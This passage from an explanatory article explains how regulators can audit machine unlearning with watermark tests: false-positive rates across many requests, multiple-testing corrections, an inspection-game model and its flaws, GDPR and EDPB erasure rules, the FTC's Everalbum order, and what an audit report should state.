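| 1% | 10.0 | 9.9 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9.7 | 1.0 | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.0 | 0.1 | 99% |
| 1 in 1 million | 6.0 | 0.001 | 99.98% |

At α = 5%, the test detects almost every ignored request, but five in six accusations are false. An honest provider has only a 5% chance of being accused in any one case, but there are 99 honest cases for every dishonest one. At α = one in 10,000, about 99% of accusations are correct, and the test misses one in ten ignored requests.

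The regulator doesn't know the number of ignored requests in advance and can estimate it only roughly. If 60 tests are positive at α = 5%, about 50 of them are probably false, which leaves about ten ignored requests. But the number of false positives has a standard deviation of about 7, so the true number of ignored requests could be from zero to about 24.

If the ten dishonest providers had each left a quarter of the watermark in place, the test would catch three or four of them at α = 5% and most likely none at α = 0.01%.

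Clearances can look more reliable than they are. At α = one in 10,000, the regulator clears about 991 cases, about 990 of them correctly. Clearing every case without a test would be right 99% of the time.

The same arithmetic applies to certificates. Suppose an auditor certifies that less than half of the mark remains, with a 5% risk of clearing a model that kept half. If ten of 1,000 models kept half, the auditor will issue about 790 certificates, and probably at most one or two will be wrong. If all 1,000 kept half, the auditor will issue about 50, all of them wrong.

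### Correcting for many tests

The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides α by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false accusation among 1,000 requests below 5%, the regulator tests each request at α = 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005. This works no matter how the tests depend on each other.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of accusations that are false. The regulator sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

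k-th smallest p-value ≤ k·q/N

where q is the accepted false discovery rate. The regulator then accuses the providers with the k smallest p-values. With q = 5% and about ten accusations, the threshold is about 10 × 0.05/1,000 = 0.0005. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation.

| Rule | Threshold for the p-value | Ignored requests caught | False accusations |
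|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.05 | 10.0 | 49.5 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | About 0.0005 | 9.6 | 0.5 |
| Bonferroni | 0.00005 | 8.7 | 0.05 |

Benjamini–Hochberg seems well suited to choosing which providers to investigate further. For fines, Bonferroni is safer, because fining an innocent provider harms it even if 95% of the other accusations are right.

Both corrections reduce power, but a stronger mark can make up for it. To catch 99% of ignored requests, the mark's strength must be about 4.0 standard deviations without a correction and 6.2 with Bonferroni for 1,000 tests, which takes about 2.5 times as many coefficients. A million tests require 7.7 standard deviations, or 3.7 times as many coefficients as with no correction, so the number of coefficients needed grows slowly with the number of tests.

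A test that ranks keys needs at least 19,999 control keys to reach the Bonferroni threshold of 0.00005, and with fewer the regulator could never accuse anyone.

### An inspection game

These calculations assume a fixed number of ignored requests, but providers may delete more carefully if they expect an inspection. Lin and colleagues model this as a game in which the provider chooses ε, with a smaller ε meaning stricter deletion. Stricter deletion makes the model less accurate, and the provider's resulting loss is G·η²/ε, where η is the share of the training data to delete and G depends on the model.

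The auditor chooses the number of tests, m, each of which costs c. If the provider fails any of them, it pays a fine F and has to unlearn again to a required level ε₀. The probability of this is

detection = 1 − ξᵐ·e^(−mε), with ξ = 1 − δ − α

The first (ε, δ) bound allows a missed-detection rate as low as ξ·e^(−ε) for one test. The formula raises this lowest rate to the power m for m independent tests. With ξ set to 1, as in the main analysis, three tests catch a provider with ε = 0.5 about 78% of the time.

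If the auditor can't influence ε, the most profitable number of tests is

m = ln(F·ε/c)/ε

as long as ε is above c/F. Below that, the expected fines don't cover the cost of testing, and the auditor runs none. For a fine of 20 times the cost of a test, this gives:

| Provider's ε | Tests | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 50% |
| 0.14 | 7.4 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 90% |
| 1 | 3.0 | 95% |

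The number of tests first rises and then falls, because very poor deletion is easy to detect. When more people request deletion, η rises and strict unlearning reduces the model's accuracy more, so the provider chooses a larger ε. If the fine and the number of requests are both high, the auditor can therefore run fewer tests and still catch the provider more often, which is the paper's most surprising result.

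The effect is small at the values used in the paper's simulations. With a fine of 20, the equilibrium formula gives a peak of about 7.4 tests when 4.6% of the data must be deleted and about 7.1 when 25% must be. With a fine of 30, the peak falls from 11.0 to 9.8. Lin and colleagues point to China, where rules from 2025 require less frequent audits of how companies handle personal information, but many other things could explain the lower frequency.

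Raising the fine improves deletion with diminishing returns, and in the simulations most of the benefit came from quite small fines. Announcing the number of tests in advance always leaves the auditor better off by the paper's measure, which combines fines, testing costs and the quality of deletion. However, if the auditor cares mostly about revenue, the announcement leads to fewer tests and weaker deletion.

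### Where the game is too optimistic

A regulator that fails a provider for any single positive test is more likely to make a false accusation. With ten independent tests at α = 5%, a properly retrained model would fail at least one about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Keeping the overall rate at 5% would require an α of about 0.5% for each test. Setting ξ to 1 leaves out the risk of false accusations, although Lin and colleagues report that their main insights also hold for other values of ξ.

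The rule can also punish a provider that already meets the required level. In the simulations ε₀ is 0.1, and by the paper's formula a provider with ε = 0.1 fails at least one of seven tests about half the time.

The assumed missed-detection rate is a more serious problem. Lin and colleagues state that they assume an ideal test whose missed-detection rate reaches the lower limit of ξ·e^(−ε). But the definition of (ε, δ)-unlearning also limits the detection rate to e^ε·α + δ, and this limit is stricter at low α. With δ = 0, no test can reach the assumed rate unless α is at least 1/(1 + e^ε).

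| ε | Smallest α that allows the assumed rate | Detection assumed at α = 5% | Highest possible detection at α = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 14.0% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 65.1% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 95.3% | 95.3% |

More tests of the same model don't solve this. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the tests' errors may be correlated, which could make additional tests less useful. The definition implies a stricter limit, because a rule that combines several tests of one model is itself a single test. Suppose 10% of the data must be removed and the fine is 20. In equilibrium, the provider then chooses an ε of about 0.17, and the auditor runs about seven tests. At α = 1% each, the seven tests have a combined false-positive rate of at most 7%, so they can catch this provider at most 8.3% of the time, whereas the paper's formula gives about 72%.

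Multiplying the missed-detection rates would make more sense if each test examined a separate run of the unlearning method, such as one for a different request. Even with these corrections, it may well be true that auditors need fewer tests when violations are easier to detect. But a regulator shouldn't use the paper's figures to decide how many inspections to run.

### What the law asks for

Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right to have personal data about them erased. People who appear in the photographer's pictures may therefore have this right, but the photographer's or the novelist's copyright claim needs a different legal basis.

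*Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), a report by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, lists six grounds for erasure and five exceptions to the right. The grounds include withdrawn consent and unlawful processing, and the exceptions include freedom of expression and the defence of legal claims. An organisation normally has one month to respond and can take up to two more. Violations can lead to fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

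Most of the 764 organisations the EDPB surveyed had not received a single erasure request in two years. Running many tests at once is therefore mainly a problem for large providers and for the authorities. Authorities often act on individual complaints, which should make a smaller share of accusations false if ignored requests are more common among complaints. If 100 of 1,000 complaints concerned ignored requests, 69% of accusations would be right at α = 5%, up from 17%. But a detector can't distinguish an ignored request from a lawful refusal, and one authority concluded in most of its complaint cases that the organisation could lawfully refuse.

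The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) is the main document for AI models. If a provider trained a model on unlawfully processed data, an authority can impose a fine or order the provider to erase part of the dataset. If partial erasure isn't possible, it can order the provider to delete the whole dataset or the model. The order has to be proportionate, and the authority may consider whether retraining would fix the problem, what retraining would cost and how much personal data is involved. The EDPB also writes that merely claiming a model is anonymous doesn't exempt it from the GDPR.

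In July 2026 the EDPB opened its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) for consultation until 30 October. It accepts in the draft that providers can't yet easily delete personal data from a trained model. For sensitive data, such as health or political opinions, it suggests that unlearning may become an alternative to retraining or output filters if algorithms "can guarantee deletion of specific data from a model". It doesn't define "guarantee" there. A negative mark test would hardly be enough, since it can easily miss half of a mark. An (ε, δ) proof would come closer, but the draft doesn't specify an acceptable ε.

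*Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a post on the law firm blog Privacy World, objects that output filters leave the data in the weights. The draft borrows some flexibility from a court ruling on search engines, but a search engine can remove a result for one person in a way anyone can verify. The post predicts that compliance will come to mean a good record of effort rather than a demonstrated reduction in harm. The draft does require providers to show that their measures are effective and to check them regularly. A mark test with a stated power could provide some evidence of whether the measures work, at least where an owner marked the data in advance.

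The US Federal Trade Commission has ordered a company to delete whole models. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, told users that deactivating their accounts would delete their photos, but kept the photos indefinitely. The settlement the FTC (2021) finalised requires the company to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it developed from users' pictures. FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra wrote that Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception", according to World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement*.

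An order like this avoids the question of how much influence remains in an unlearned model. A mark test could still help enforce it by checking whether a company's next model learned from the deleted model's outputs. The settlement also required a compliance report after one year, which the FTC said it would make public, according to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*.

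### What an audit report should state

A regulator who reads only "no watermark detected (α = 1 in 10,000)" can't tell whether the test could have found anything. For the photographer's pictures, a useful report might contain these entries:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Key registration | Random key; hash registered before publication; no other keys registered |
| Strength before deletion | T = 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10 |
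| False-positive rate | 1 in 10,000; one of 1,000 requests tested together |
| Power | 90% if the whole mark remains, 11% if half remains, 0.7% if a quarter remains |
| Reading after deletion | T = 0.02 |
| Upper bound | Less than 37% of the mark remains, with 95% confidence |
| Detector check | Marks in the retain set as strong as before |
| Access | Weights of both models; same version that customers use |

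The report should also give the wider bound of about 55%, which allows for uncertainty in the original strength, and say whether the 95% confidence applies to this request alone or to all 1,000 together.

These figures show the regulator that it has no reason to accuse the company and that the test would probably have missed half of the mark.

A public report should include only the hash of the key. The regulator can receive the key itself in confidence, so that another expert can repeat the test without revealing to the company which pattern to remove.
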